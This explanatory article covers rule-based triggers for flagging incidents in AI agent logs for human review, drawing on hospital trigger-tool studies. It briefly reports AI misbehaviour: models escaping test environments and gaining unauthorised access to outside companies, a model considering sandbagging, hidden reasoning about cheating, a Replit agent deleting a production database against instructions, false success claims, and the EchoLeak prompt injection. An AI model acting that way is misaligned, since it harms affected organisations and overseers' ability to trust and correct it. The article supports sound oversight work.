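# Rule-based triggers for flagging incidents in AI agent logs for human review

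## What is a rule-based trigger, and what is it for?

Organisations that run AI agents store far more records of the agents' work than their staff can read, and very few contain anything that went wrong. A rule-based trigger is a fixed, written criterion for choosing which records to read. A program applies it to the whole collection and marks the records that match, so that a person can read them and decide what happened. The method comes from hospitals, where staff use it to find patient harm in medical records. Griffin and Resar (2009) trace the idea to 1974 in *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events*, the manual for one of the most widely used versions.

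A review by the AI developer Anthropic shows how rare incidents can be in agent logs. In July 2026 its competitor OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, and Anthropic then checked the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet and then gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. The review covered 141,006 runs, and six of them, or about one in 23,500, contained such access, according to SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*. A later search found four cases in roughly 481 million transcripts, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. One of the four dated from January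 but was not discovered until August.

No team could realistically have read all this. Griffin and Resar allow a trained reviewer 20 minutes per hospital record. At that pace, one person working full-time would need 47,000 hours, or about 26 years, to read the 141,006 runs alone, and would find an affected run about once every four years.

### The basic terms

An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a browser, a database or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, distinguishes agents from chatbots, which mainly answer a user's questions turn by turn.

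A *trace* is the ordered record of one agent run: inputs, model outputs, tool calls, tool results, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) points out that traces are hard to check because they are long. The *log* is the stored collection of traces and system events that a trigger searches. Dubois and colleagues instead use "log" for any record that comes from using an AI system.

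An *incident* is an event in a trace that, in a reviewer's judgement, meets a written definition of harm, near-harm or unauthorised action. The definition has to be in writing because people draw the line in different places. Griffin and Resar count only injuries that patients actually suffered. The World Health Organization's vocabulary also covers near misses, which are events that could have caused injury but did not, through luck or intervention (summarised in Bailey, Tickle and colleagues, 2015, *Systematic review of patient safety interventions in dentistry*). If an agent tries to erase a customer database and the system refuses permission, a definition that includes near-harm counts the event as an incident, but a harm-only definition does not.

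A *trigger* is a fixed rule with stated criteria that marks a record for human review, and a *flag* is one match of a trigger in one record. *Record review* is a person's structured reading of the record to decide whether an incident occurred. A flag alone does not establish that one did. Griffin and Resar warn new reviewers to expect many flags and far fewer adverse events (the hospital term for incidents of harm). They allow a few exceptions where the flagged event is itself the harm, such as a severe tear during childbirth.

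### A rule selects, a person decides

Trigger-based review has two stages. In the manual version that hospitals use, a nurse typically screens the records for triggers, and a physician then examines those in which the nurse found one (Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson, 2025, *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients*). If the records are electronic, a program can do the screening, and the rule is called an *e-trigger*. A program can check a million records against a rule for very little money, so trained reviewers, who are more expensive, only need to examine the records that match.

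The standard hospital example is naloxone, a drug that reverses the effect of opioids. A patient on a ward who receives naloxone may well have had too much morphine beforehand, so each dose is a reason to check the chart. Eckstrand, Habib and colleagues (2009), in *Computerized surveillance of opioid-related adverse drug events in perioperative care*, ran this rule for a year over 36,533 surgical encounters at Duke University Hospital. It produced 419 flags. The team set aside 318 of them because those patients had received the drug during the operation, when anaesthetists seldom recorded why they gave it. A pharmacist read the charts behind the other 101 and confirmed 69 as harm from opioids. Of the 32 rejected, 13 came from infusions given to relieve itching. The review took about three hours a week.

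How useful naloxone is as a trigger depends on where the patient is. In an emergency department, it more often points to an overdose that the patient took at home, and PSNet's *Triggers*, a glossary entry on a US government patient-safety site, gives the trigger little value there. PSNet's *Triggers and Trigger Tools* (2019) notes that the rule also misses the many milder cases in which nobody needed to give the antidote. Lima, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Opioid use and naloxone-identified suspected opioid-related adverse events*, reviewed 284 naloxone records at a Brazilian children's hospital and classed 109 as suspected opioid events, but this count likewise excludes events that staff managed without naloxone.

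A comparable rule for agents might flag any trace in which the agent issues a delete command for a file outside the folder assigned to its task.

For example, a user asks an agent to tidy up the code in one project folder. Afterwards, a program finds the deletions among the shell commands in the trace, works out the full path of each target, and flags the trace because one target is outside the project folder. A reviewer opens the trace at that command and reads the user's request, the steps that led up to the deletion, and the system's reply. The reviewer may find that the agent harmlessly removed a temporary file it had created a minute earlier, that the user asked for the deletion in a later message, or that the agent erased a colleague's work.

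The rule cannot separate these cases, but a two-stage method does not require it to. Missed incidents are a more serious problem. An agent can destroy data without any delete command appearing among the shell calls, for example by overwriting a file with empty content or deleting it from inside a script.

### Alarms, language-model scanners and random audits

A review trigger runs after the agent has finished and does not change the run, whereas an alarm that stops an action has to work while the agent is running. *AIR* (2026) presents an alarm system of this kind for language-model agents. Each rule specifies a tool call to watch for, a check for whether an incident has occurred, and a remedy, and the system applies the rules inside the agent's own execution loop. (The paper also uses the word "trigger", but for the part of a rule that specifies the tool call.) Hospitals use live triggers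 too, although these usually alert a clinician and do not block anything.

The delete rule could be used to choose logs for review or to block commands, but false alarms do more harm when it blocks commands. A reviewer loses a few minutes to a false flag, whereas a wrongly blocked command interrupts legitimate work, and people who get too many false alarms stop paying attention. According to PSNet's glossary entry, a safety programme might reasonably review four false alarms for every true event, but front-line staff would object to the same ratio and eventually ignore the system. A rule that is good enough for choosing what to read may therefore be much too loose for blocking commands.

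A *language-model scanner*, or LLM judge, is a language model prompted to read a trace and label it. It returns a verdict, such as that the agent refused the task, whereas a trigger returns only a match. Dubois and colleagues suspected that models were declining parts of a set of hacking exercises, and first searched the transcripts for the fixed terms "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals, but the team found others, worded quite differently, by reading transcripts by hand. They then switched to a language-model scanner with four categories, from no refusal to outright refusal.

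Fixed rules do better than scanners with events that leave a standard mark, such as a "permission denied" error or a call to a particular tool. A rule always gives the same result on the same trace, and the reviewer can see which line matched. A scanner can pick up behaviour without anyone specifying the exact wording in advance, but someone has to check whether its output is correct. Dubois and colleagues advise testing scanners against human labels and repeating the test whenever the underlying model changes. They also describe using a scanner only to select cases for a person to read, which is the same job a trigger does, but without a fixed criterion.

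A random audit gives every record the same chance of selection, whatever its content. This is a sound way to estimate how common rare incidents are, but it finds them slowly. The Global Trigger Tool combines a random audit with triggers. Griffin and Resar have hospitals draw ten records at random every two weeks, and reviewers use a list of triggers to get through them quickly. This gives managers a rate of harm to follow over time, though according to the manual the tool will not catch every event. Reviewers run a trigger over an entire log for a different purpose, which is to find as many incidents as they can in the reading hours available.

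### The four cells

Scoring a trigger means comparing its flags with a *reference standard*, usually the verdict of one or more human reviewers. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 traces in a log contain an incident. The trigger flags 50 traces, including 15 of those 20. Each trace counts once, even if the rule matches several times in it.

| | Incident | No incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 35 | 50 |
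| Not flagged | 5 | 945 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The numbers are invented, but a 2% rate is within the range of real records. Bailey and colleagues cite a Dutch study that found 18 adverse events, three of them near misses, in 1,000 dental records. Five measures follow from the table.

| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all traces that contain an incident | 20 / 1,000 | 2% |
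| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of flagged traces that review confirms as incidents | 15 / 50 | 30% |
| Sensitivity | Share of all incidents that the trigger flags | 15 / 20 | 75% |
| Specificity | Share of incident-free traces that the trigger leaves unflagged | 945 / 980 | 96.4% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | Share of unflagged traces that are free of incidents | 945 / 950 | 99.5% |

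In machine learning, PPV goes by the name of precision and sensitivity by that of recall.

PPV determines how many traces the reviewers read for each incident they find. At 30%, they read between three and four, compared with 50 if they picked traces at random. The same rule would have a lower PPV in a log where incidents were rarer. Sensitivity determines what share of incidents the reviewers miss, which here is a quarter.

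Specificity and NPV are the highest figures in the table and the least informative, because 980 of the 1,000 traces contain no incident, and almost any rule that flags few traces will leave most of those 980 unflagged. It is useful to compare the trigger with two worthless rules, one that flags 50 traces at random and one that never flags anything.

| Measure | Trigger in the example | 50 traces by lottery (on average) | No flags at all |
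|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 30% | 2% | undefined |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 5% | 0% |
| Specificity | 96.4% | 95% | 100% |
| NPV | 99.5% | 98% | 98% |

The lottery's specificity and NPV are both within 1.5 percentage points of the real trigger's, and the rule that never flags anything has perfect specificity. Overall accuracy, the share of all traces that a rule sorts correctly, is no better a guide, since the trigger scores 96% and the rule that never flags anything scores 98%.

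These measures also change little when a trigger's quality changes moderately. If the trigger produced 70 false flags instead of 35, specificity would fall only from 96.4% to 92.9%, but PPV would fall from 30% to under 18% and reviewers would have 85 traces to read instead of 50. If it still flagged 50 traces but caught only 5 of the 20 incidents, sensitivity would fall to 25%, while NPV would still be 98.4%. An NPV of 99% is therefore not evidence that a trigger finds most incidents unless the prevalence is reported with it.

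PPV is easier to measure than sensitivity. Reviewers who read every flagged trace fill in the top row of the four-cell table, which is enough to calculate PPV. Sensitivity also requires the bottom row, so reviewers would have to read unflagged traces too. Eckstrand and colleagues reported a PPV of 68.3% for their postoperative naloxone rule, but they did not calculate its sensitivity because there were too many unflagged charts to review. Similarly, an organisation that reviews only flagged agent traces can count the 35 false flags but not the 5 missed incidents.

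## How well have triggers found harm in hospital records?

Researchers have tested triggers on hospital records since the 1980s. Most of the published figures are positive predictive values. Sensitivity figures are much rarer and should be considered separately.

### From screening criteria to e-triggers

The first large study was the Harvard Medical Practice Study, published in 1991, which used 1984 records from New York hospitals. Nurses checked 30,121 records against a list of screening criteria, and physicians read those that met at least one. According to *Design of a retrospective patient record study*, researchers in Australia, the UK, New Zealand and Canada later used the same method nationwide.

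*Direct medical costs of adverse events in Dutch hospitals* lists all 18 criteria. Some are plain facts, such as a cardiac arrest or an unplanned return to the operating room. Others require judgement, such as an inappropriate discharge. The last criterion, which a nurse can apply but a simple program cannot, covers any undesirable outcome that the other 17 leave out.

The Harvard method takes a lot of staff time. Gutiérrez-Mendoza and colleagues report that in one Canadian study the first stage took 30 minutes per record and the second 32. In 2003 the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a US organisation, published a faster alternative, the Global Trigger Tool, and revised it in 2009. The tool has 53 triggers in six modules. Many, such as a dose of vitamin K or a blood glucose below 50 mg/dL, are narrower than the Harvard criteria.

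The two methods also differ in how serious an injury must be to count. The Harvard researchers counted an injury only if it led to death, disability at discharge or a longer stay, a definition quoted in *The occurrence, types, consequences and preventability of in-hospital adverse events*. The Global Trigger Tool has no such threshold, so a brief allergic reaction to a drug counts.

E-triggers followed once hospitals kept their records in databases. They are typically queries with preset inclusion and exclusion criteria that staff adapt to each site, as in *Monitoring Diagnostic Safety Risks in Emergency Departments*. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (Khan, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes e-triggers for missed diagnoses that flag unexpected return visits or patients who suddenly need more intensive care. Some can detect a delayed diagnosis before it harms the patient.

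### The averages from 100 studies

The broadest survey of the evidence, a 2025 review by Gutiérrez-Mendoza and colleagues, covers 100 studies from 37 countries and more than 550,000 hospital records. Of these studies, 66 reported no predictive value. The other 34 reported values for a whole tool, single triggers or both, and the values for single triggers ranged from 0 to 100%. For the two main tools, the reviewers averaged the values they found.

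| Measure | Global Trigger Tool | Harvard criteria |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | 54.5% | 43.9% |
| Sensitivity | 86.6% | 84.5% |
| Specificity | 68.2% | 11.5% |
| NPV | 80.9% | 37.8% |
| Studies that gave any value | 10 of 75 | 5 of 15 |

The reviewers' averages for the Global Trigger Tool come from only 10 of the 75 studies that used it. Nobody knows whether the other 65 would have produced similar figures, so the averages don't justify much confidence in the reviewers' conclusion that the tool has "relatively strong predictive values".

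The averages are also unweighted, so a small study counts as much as a large one. The Harvard sensitivity is the mean of four values. Two of them come from two reviewers in a Japanese study of 200 records, and only one comes from the original study of 30,121 records. The review does not include a formal meta-analysis because the studies' methods differed too much.

The Harvard specificity and NPV come from a single Spanish study whose figures are inconsistent. Its predictive values imply that 37.9% of flagged records and 62.2% of unflagged records contained an adverse event. The share across all records would have to lie between those two numbers, but the review lists it as 11.9%. The predictive values probably describe a subset of the records in which adverse events were much more common. The study's figures also make the criteria look worse than chance, since the criteria flagged 73.9%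 of the records with an event and 88.5% of those without one.

The Global Trigger Tool's averages have a similar problem. A tool with the PPV, sensitivity and specificity in the table would have an NPV of about 92%, but the table gives 80.9%. The most likely explanation is that each average comes from a different small set of studies. If so, the column doesn't describe the tool's performance in any one setting.

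Differences in prevalence matter even more. Among studies that used the original Global Trigger Tool, the share of patients with an adverse event ranged from 7.2% to 35.1%. A tool with the average sensitivity and specificity would have a PPV of 17% at the low end of that range and 60% at the high end.

Studies also differ in what they count as harm from care. In those that *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events* compares, physicians typically used a six-point scale to rate how likely it was that care had caused the injury. Two studies accepted a score of 2 or more, and four required at least 4. Reviewers confirm more flags with the lower cut-off, which raises the PPV.

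An earlier review, which Gutiérrez-Mendoza and colleagues cite, put the Global Trigger Tool's PPV at 30.4% across eight studies. The gap between that figure and 54.5% gives some idea of how much the average depends on which studies are included.

### One study, several positive predictive values

Even within one study, PPV depends on what the researchers count. *Validation of triggers and development of a pediatric trigger tool* (Unbeck, Lindemalm and colleagues, 2014) tested 88 triggers on 600 randomly chosen admissions to a Swedish children's hospital. Nurses searched the records and found 3,598 matches in 417 of them, counting repeated matches of the same trigger in one record. They judged every match in 121 of those records to be a false alarm and passed the other 296 records to physicians, who confirmed at least one adverse event in 204.

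| What is counted | Total | Confirmed | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every match of a trigger | 3,598 | 824 | 22.9% |
| Records with at least one match | 417 | 204 | 48.9% |
| Records that nurses passed to physicians | 296 | 204 | 68.9% |

The paper reports the first two figures as PPVs and the third as the agreement between nurses and physicians. A manager estimating how many flagged charts contain harm needs the 48.9% figure. The 68.9% figure reflects both the triggers and the nurses' judgement, so it is a poor guide to how the triggers would perform alone.

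The figure for matches is low partly because a few triggers matched repeatedly in the same patients. The blood transfusion trigger matched 400 times in 72 patients, and only 18 of those matches related to an adverse event. A trigger for failing heart, lung or neurological function matched 778 times, and 32 of those matches related to an adverse event. Without these two triggers, the PPV for matches would rise from 22.9% to 32%.

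The counting rules lowered the figure further. If a child had one haemorrhage and needed five transfusions, the nurse recorded five matches but the physician recorded one trigger linked to one adverse event. The trigger scored one out of five, although all five transfusions pointed to real harm. Unbeck and colleagues write that the physicians should have counted as the nurses did. In other cases the error raised the figure. Nurses recorded 60 matches for leaking intravenous drips and physicians linked 71 to adverse events, which the team reported as a PPV of 100%.

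Several other triggers also had a PPV of 100%, but on very few matches. The one for hallucinations and delirium matched once in 600 records, and the one for pneumonia in ventilated patients matched twice. Some of the triggers with the highest PPVs, such as pressure ulcers, are harms in themselves, so a match needs little further confirmation. These cases help to explain why PPVs for single triggers so often range from 0 to 100%.

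Changing the definition of harm can change the results as much as changing the unit of counting. Unbeck and colleagues cite a paediatric study in which reviewers found 340 injuries in 180 records, but only 89 of those records met the study's narrower definition of an adverse event. *Retrospective record review in proactive patient safety work* scored Harvard-type criteria against incidents that had caused no harm. The overall PPV was 27.7%. Unplanned readmission, an obvious candidate for detecting injuries, was right in only 3 of 85 matches. The criterion with the highest PPV, 82.8%, was the catch-all for any other undesirable outcome, which depends almost entirely on the nurse's judgement.

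### Automated triggers in practice

Results vary just as widely when a program searches the records. *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health Records* (Musy, Ausserhofer and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 11 studies and found PPVs from 0 to 100%, with a median of 40%. The PPV of the naloxone rule ranged from 20% to 91% across five studies, and the 68.3% from Duke University Hospital is well within that range. The PPV of a rule for low blood sugar ranged from 15.8% to 60% across six studies.

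Part of the variation comes from studies setting different thresholds for the same trigger. One common trigger uses the INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots. Some studies flagged values of 6 or more, while others flagged anything above 4, which brings in many milder cases. The studies also covered different patients, from children with cancer to adults on general wards, and defined adverse events differently. Musy and colleagues could not work out how much each factor contributed, partly because four of the 11 studies did not report how many patients they had included.

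A more recent study shows how low PPV can fall when a trigger is broad and the target is rare. Mahajan, White and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers*, looked for missed opportunities to make the right diagnosis in five US children's emergency departments, which together have about 388,000 visits a year. They used three rules:

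- the child came back unexpectedly within 10 days and the hospital admitted them;
- the child moved to intensive care within 24 hours of admission;
- the child died within 24 hours of arrival or admission.

The first rule flagged 7,615 records, so the team took a random sample of 400 per hospital, along with every record flagged by the other two rules. An emergency physician looked briefly through each of the resulting 2,937 records. The physicians set aside 2,786 as very unlikely to involve a missed diagnosis, for instance because the return visit was unrelated to the first. They reviewed the other 151 in detail with a structured form, the Revised Safer Dx Instrument, and confirmed a missed diagnosis in 76.

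The triggers' positive predictive value is 2.6% across all flagged records and 50.3% across the records that received a detailed review. The paper's abstract emphasizes the second figure and calls the process effective, but that figure excludes the 95% of flags that physicians had already discarded. A hospital using these triggers would need to look at about 39 flagged records for each missed diagnosis it confirmed, although most would need only a brief look.

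Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that the brief look may also have discarded real cases. If 2% of the 2,786 discarded records involved a missed diagnosis, the true total would be about 132 instead of 76. Based on earlier research, the team had expected to find 182. The return-visit rule had a PPV of 3.0% and the intensive-care rule 1.9%, while the death rule produced 112 flags and no confirmed cases. Many of the children who died may have been beyond help when they arrived, so a serious outcome is not necessarily a good trigger.

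### Studies that read the unflagged records

The PPVs above don't measure how much harm the triggers missed. In the Swedish study, physicians did not read the 183 records without a match or the 121 that nurses had set aside. Mahajan and colleagues also had no comparison group of unflagged visits, and they suggest a comparison with randomly selected records for future research.

Pérez Zapata, Rodríguez Cuéllar and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Power of the "Trigger Tool" for the detection of adverse events*, applied 40 triggers to the records of 1,132 general surgery operations at 31 Spanish hospitals. Reviewers searched every record, including those with no triggers, and found adverse events in 31.5% of patients. The triggers had a sensitivity of 86.3%, a specificity of 79.6%, a positive predictive value of 66.5% and a negative predictive value of 92.5%.

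The published percentages imply that the triggers flagged about four in ten records and caught 308 of the 357 patients with an adverse event, missing 49. Flagging the same number of records at random would have caught about 41% of the affected patients, with a PPV of 31.5%, so the triggers did about twice as well as chance on both measures. This is a useful result, but physicians had to examine a large share of all the records.

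The 86.3% figure may be optimistic. The paper describes no blinding, so a reviewer who had just found a trigger may have searched that record harder for harm. The hospitals were also a convenience sample. The team then cut the list to the 12 most useful triggers, which had a sensitivity of 83.5% and a specificity of 83.3%. However, the team chose and tested the 12 on the same records, and it says the shorter list needs validation in future studies.

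Sensitivity looks lower in the two automated studies that Musy and colleagues could compare with manual review. In the first, a program searched 500 records for pressure ulcers and missed 12 of 40. In the second, O'Leary and colleagues (2013) ran database queries on the records of 250 patients at a US hospital. The queries missed 20 of 44 adverse drug events, and 40 of 86 adverse events across all categories. These samples are small, but they suggest that a program can miss nearly half of what people find with a similar list of triggers.

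An automated rule has also achieved perfect sensitivity, on an easier task. *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine* (Marcin, Werthmüller et al., 2026) compared the diagnosis that 1,204 patients received in four Swiss emergency departments with their diagnosis up to 14 days later. Both diagnoses had codes from the International Classification of Diseases, which arranges diseases in a branching tree. The rule flagged a patient if the two codes were at least two steps apart in the tree.

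The trigger flagged 263 patients, including all 101 whose diagnoses the physicians had judged to differ, so the PPV was 38.4%. In 88 of the 162 false flags, the later diagnosis was only more precise, and another 60 were new complications that nobody could have foreseen. Raising the cut-off to five steps increased the PPV to 44% but lowered sensitivity to 90%.

The 100% mainly shows that counting steps is a good substitute for a physician's comparison, because the physicians and the rule compared the same pairs of diagnoses. It does not show that the rule catches every diagnostic error. If nobody ever corrected an error, the two diagnoses would match and the rule would not flag the case. The researchers also assumed that diagnoses had not changed for the 303 patients who had no documented care after they left.

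Reading every record takes a lot of work, so a primary-care study by Hardeep Singh and colleagues reviewed only a selection. *Accuracy of the Safer Dx Instrument to Identify Diagnostic Errors* describes the part of the study done at a US Department of Veterans Affairs site. The researchers selected 886 records that a trigger had flagged because of an unexpected hospitalisation or return visit, and added 414 unflagged records as controls. They excluded records with too little information to judge, which left 1,169. At least two reviewers independently checked each of these for diagnostic errors.

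The controls provide a baseline error rate for unflagged visits, which a study of flagged records alone lacks. A trigger with a PPV of 5% is valuable if 0.1% of unflagged visits contain an error, and close to useless if 4% do. The controls also give a first indication of how many errors the trigger misses. If most visits are unflagged, that number can be large even when their error rate is low.

### What carries over to agent logs

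Hospital records and agent logs are both too numerous to read in full, and both are incomplete. Khan and colleagues warn that hospital algorithms depend on data that may be inaccurate or not fully represent the care a patient received. An agent's log can likewise omit what happened in an outside system after the agent sent a command.

Agent logs are easier to search consistently than hospital records, because a program that looks for a fixed pattern in tool calls finds the same matches every time. The nurses in the Swedish study searched for triggers by hand, and when two of them checked the same record, they identified exactly the same triggers only 46.1% of the time.

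Many hospital triggers detect a response to harm, such as an antidote, a repeat operation or a move to intensive care, rather than the harm itself. They work because trained staff watch patients and record what they do. Triggers like these are also harder to use on agent logs because an agent may run with nobody watching. In that case no one responds to the harm, and the log contains no response for a trigger to detect.

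Hospital records also follow the patient over time. The general-surgery reviewers could look at the 30 days after discharge, and the Swiss rule relied on a second diagnosis. An agent's trace ends when the run ends, so if a deleted file turns out to matter a week later, the evidence will be outside the trace. Hospitals have shared codes for diagnoses and standard names for drugs and laboratory tests, but their e-triggers still need adjusting from site to site. Agent developers can name and format their tools as they like, so a rule written for one system may match nothing in another.

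The largest difference is prevalence. Adverse events affected 31.5% of the Spanish surgical patients, whereas only six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic checked contained unauthorised access. A trigger with the sensitivity and specificity of the Spanish tool would flag about 28,800 of those runs, of which about five would contain unauthorised access. Its PPV would drop from 66.5% to about 0.02%. To catch five of the six with a PPV of 30%, the trigger could raise no more than about 12 false flags, which would require a specificity above 99.99%.

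## What do agent logs record, and which incidents leave a mark in them?

A trigger can match only what the log contains, which depends on what the developer chose to record and how long they chose to keep it. Even with a complete log, a trigger can't catch some incidents, because nothing in the log distinguishes them from ordinary work.

### The fields of an agent log

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes that developers store by default everything that goes into and comes out of an agent, including the software around the model. The records are meant to explain incidents that somebody has already reported. A trigger has to detect incidents, but it needs largely the same fields.

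**Instructions** include the user's request and the system prompt, which is the text the developer supplies for every run. Without them, a reviewer can see that an agent deleted a folder but not whether the user asked for it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent received, because several parties supply parts of the instructions. On long runs, many agents also replace earlier messages with a summary to save space, and *TrajectoryDB* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes agents that break a rule because the summary left it out. A reviewer can diagnose this only if the log keeps the original messages.

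An agent also reads web pages, emails and files, which may contain prompt injections, planted text that the model follows as if it were an instruction. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract private data. The public advisories describe what happened, but to establish why the agent complied, investigators would also need the email as the agent received it, the intermediate prompts and the agent's outputs.

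**Model outputs and reasoning text.** Some models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and some providers return that text. Kirgis and colleagues consider it especially important because intentions often appear there before the model acts. They cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 model considered deliberately doing badly on a capability test, then answered honestly. A log without the reasoning would show only a correct answer. Reasoning text is incomplete evidence, though, because it does not always match how the model reached its answer. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behaviour.

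**Tool calls, results and errors.** The arguments of a call show what the agent tried to do, and the result or error shows what happened. If the log holds only the tool's name, a reviewer learns that the agent used the shell 40 times but not which commands it ran. If it holds arguments but no results, the reviewer cannot tell a failed deletion from a completed one, or near-harm from harm. Ezell and colleagues also recommend recording the state of a tool before and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Otherwise a log may show that an agent overwrote a file but not what the file contained before.

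**Timestamps and identifiers.** A rule that looks for several failures in a row depends on identifying which calls belong to the same run. Zheng and Yang found that this information is often only implicit in stored records. If session identifiers are missing, a program may have to link requests by the text they share. In a month of records from a production system, consecutive requests in one workflow could be hours or days apart, and the longest sessions lasted weeks. Agents can also start subagents, splitting one task across several sessions.

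**Identities and permissions.** To decide whether an agent went beyond its authority, a reviewer needs to know who authorised the run and for which systems. Few trace fields record this directly, so an organisation may have to add it from its access-control system.

**System events outside the agent.** Databases, firewalls and login services keep their own records. For example, a file server records deletions made from inside a script, which the agent's trace may not show. Triggers can use these records only if an organisation can match them to the right run, usually by time and account.

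Some of this data is kept only briefly. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. A developer cannot run a new trigger over traces that were deleted or never stored. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage where incidents are more likely or more serious, for instance when an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases from a user's account.

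### What the shared format records by default

A common format would let one rule run on many systems. The main candidate is OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines standard names for software monitoring data. Its conventions for generative AI cover model calls, agent runs and tool calls, but they treat most of the content as optional. The levels below come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. (A span is the record of one operation.)

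| Field | Status |
|---|---|
| Type of operation, such as a tool call | Required |
| Type of error | Required if the operation failed |
| Agent and conversation identifiers | Required when available |
| Tool name | Recommended |
| Tool arguments and results | Opt-in |
| System instructions and user messages | Opt-in |
| Model outputs | Opt-in |

Opt-in fields stay empty unless the developer switches them on. OpenTelemetry explains that their content is often large and sensitive, and that storing it may raise costs or conflict with regulation. For production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, it recommends storing the content separately and recording only a reference to it. A trigger program then also needs access to that storage. Developers may also shorten long messages, which can make a rule miss a phrase near the end.

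Logs also lose detail about errors. The result field is meant for successful calls, while the error field holds a short category such as "timeout" or "500". A rule can use these categories to count failures but may not be able to identify which file or account the agent was trying to reach.

Permissions are a larger gap. The standard fields identify the agent's name and version, which helps a programmer trace a fault, but TinyFish, a company that writes about web agents, observes that an auditor wants to know who authorised the agent, under what limits, and whether those limits held. Logs can also omit a model's reasoning while showing that it reasoned at length, because the field list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* includes a count of reasoning tokens (the units in which models process text).

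The format is also still changing. In June 2026 the project moved all its generative AI conventions to a separate repository, according to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026). The software vendor TrueFoundry describes them as in development and advises users to track versions. Earlier changes removed the old fields for prompts and completions, and OpenTelemetry tells existing software to keep using the older version of the conventions by default. Two systems can therefore follow the conventions but use different field names.

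A trigger that searches for an outdated field name will return no flags, which looks the same as a week with nothing to flag. OpenTelemetry (2026) describes the same problem in monitoring generally, where an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. A team can guard against this by counting each day how many traces arrived and how many had the fields its triggers use.

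### From incident to candidate trigger

The table below lists seven kinds of incident and the mark each tends to leave in the logs. The triggers are starting points that a team would still have to write out in full and test on its own traces.

| Incident | Visible mark | Candidate trigger | Fields needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive command | A command that deletes files, drops a database table or erases version history | Flag deletions outside the task's folder and any command that drops a table | Tool arguments |
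| Access outside the granted scope | A call to an account or system that the task does not cover, or a permission error | Flag calls to anything not on the task's list, and permission errors followed by a successful call to the same system | Tool arguments, errors, permissions |
| Secret in an output | Text in the format of an access key or private key | Flag known key formats in messages and outgoing calls | Model outputs, tool arguments |
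| Unexpected network destination | A web or network address that is not on the approved list | Flag any connection to an unlisted address | Tool arguments, firewall records |
| Repeated failing calls | The same tool fails again and again | Flag five consecutive failures of one tool with the same error type | Tool names, errors, order of calls |
| Claim of success without a matching result | A final message that reports passing tests, with no successful test run before it | Flag the claim if the last test run failed or no test run exists | Model outputs, tool arguments and results |
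| User correction | A message such as "undo that" or "I told you not to" | Flag listed phrases in user messages that follow an agent's action | User messages, order of events |

With OpenTelemetry's default settings, only the rule for repeated failures could run as written. The other six each need at least one opt-in field or a record from outside the trace. An organisation that wants to use triggers therefore has to choose its recording settings beforehand, because it cannot recover arguments it never stored.

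Destructive commands are among the easier events to flag with rules. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent on the Replit platform that reportedly deleted a live production database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes and despite repeated instructions not to make any. Kirgis and colleagues use database deletion as an example of an event so rare that people can easily check every match by hand. They advise focusing on avoiding missed cases, which favours a broad rule even if it produces more false flags.

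Repeated failures are a much weaker sign of an incident. In some of the evaluations that Kirgis and colleagues surveyed, tool-use errors accounted for more than half of failed tasks, and most such runs are probably ordinary failures rather than incidents. An agent that gets a permission error and then reaches the same system another way deserves more attention, although this can also be innocent. For example, a user may have granted the missing permission in between.

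How well the network rule works depends on the agent's job. If an agent does open-ended research on the web, nearly every address is new, and the rule would flag most runs. For an agent in an isolated test environment, any outside connection is suspicious. Secrets also vary in how easy they are to detect. Many access keys have a fixed prefix and length that a program can recognise, whereas a password made of ordinary words looks like any other text.

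False claims of success are difficult to catch with a fixed rule because an agent can phrase them in many ways, such as "all tests pass", "everything works now" or "done". Test results are more regular, since test programs usually finish with a standard code for success or failure. A rule can therefore ignore the agent's wording and flag every run that ended after a failed test. It would also flag runs in which the agent honestly reported the failure, and a reviewer would have to separate those from the false claims.

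A user's correction may point to harm that no specific rule covers. This makes corrections the closest equivalent to naloxone in hospital records, where use of the drug can alert reviewers to a possible opioid overdose. But many corrections are about style or a misunderstood request, and an unsupervised agent may receive none.

### Incidents without a distinctive mark

Suppose a user asks an agent for a company's 2025 revenue. The agent opens the right spreadsheet, copies the figure from the 2024 column and puts it in a well-written report. Every tool call succeeds. A rule that checks whether each number in the report also appears in a tool result would find the figure there and not flag the trace. A reviewer would have to read the spreadsheet's column headings to notice the mistake.

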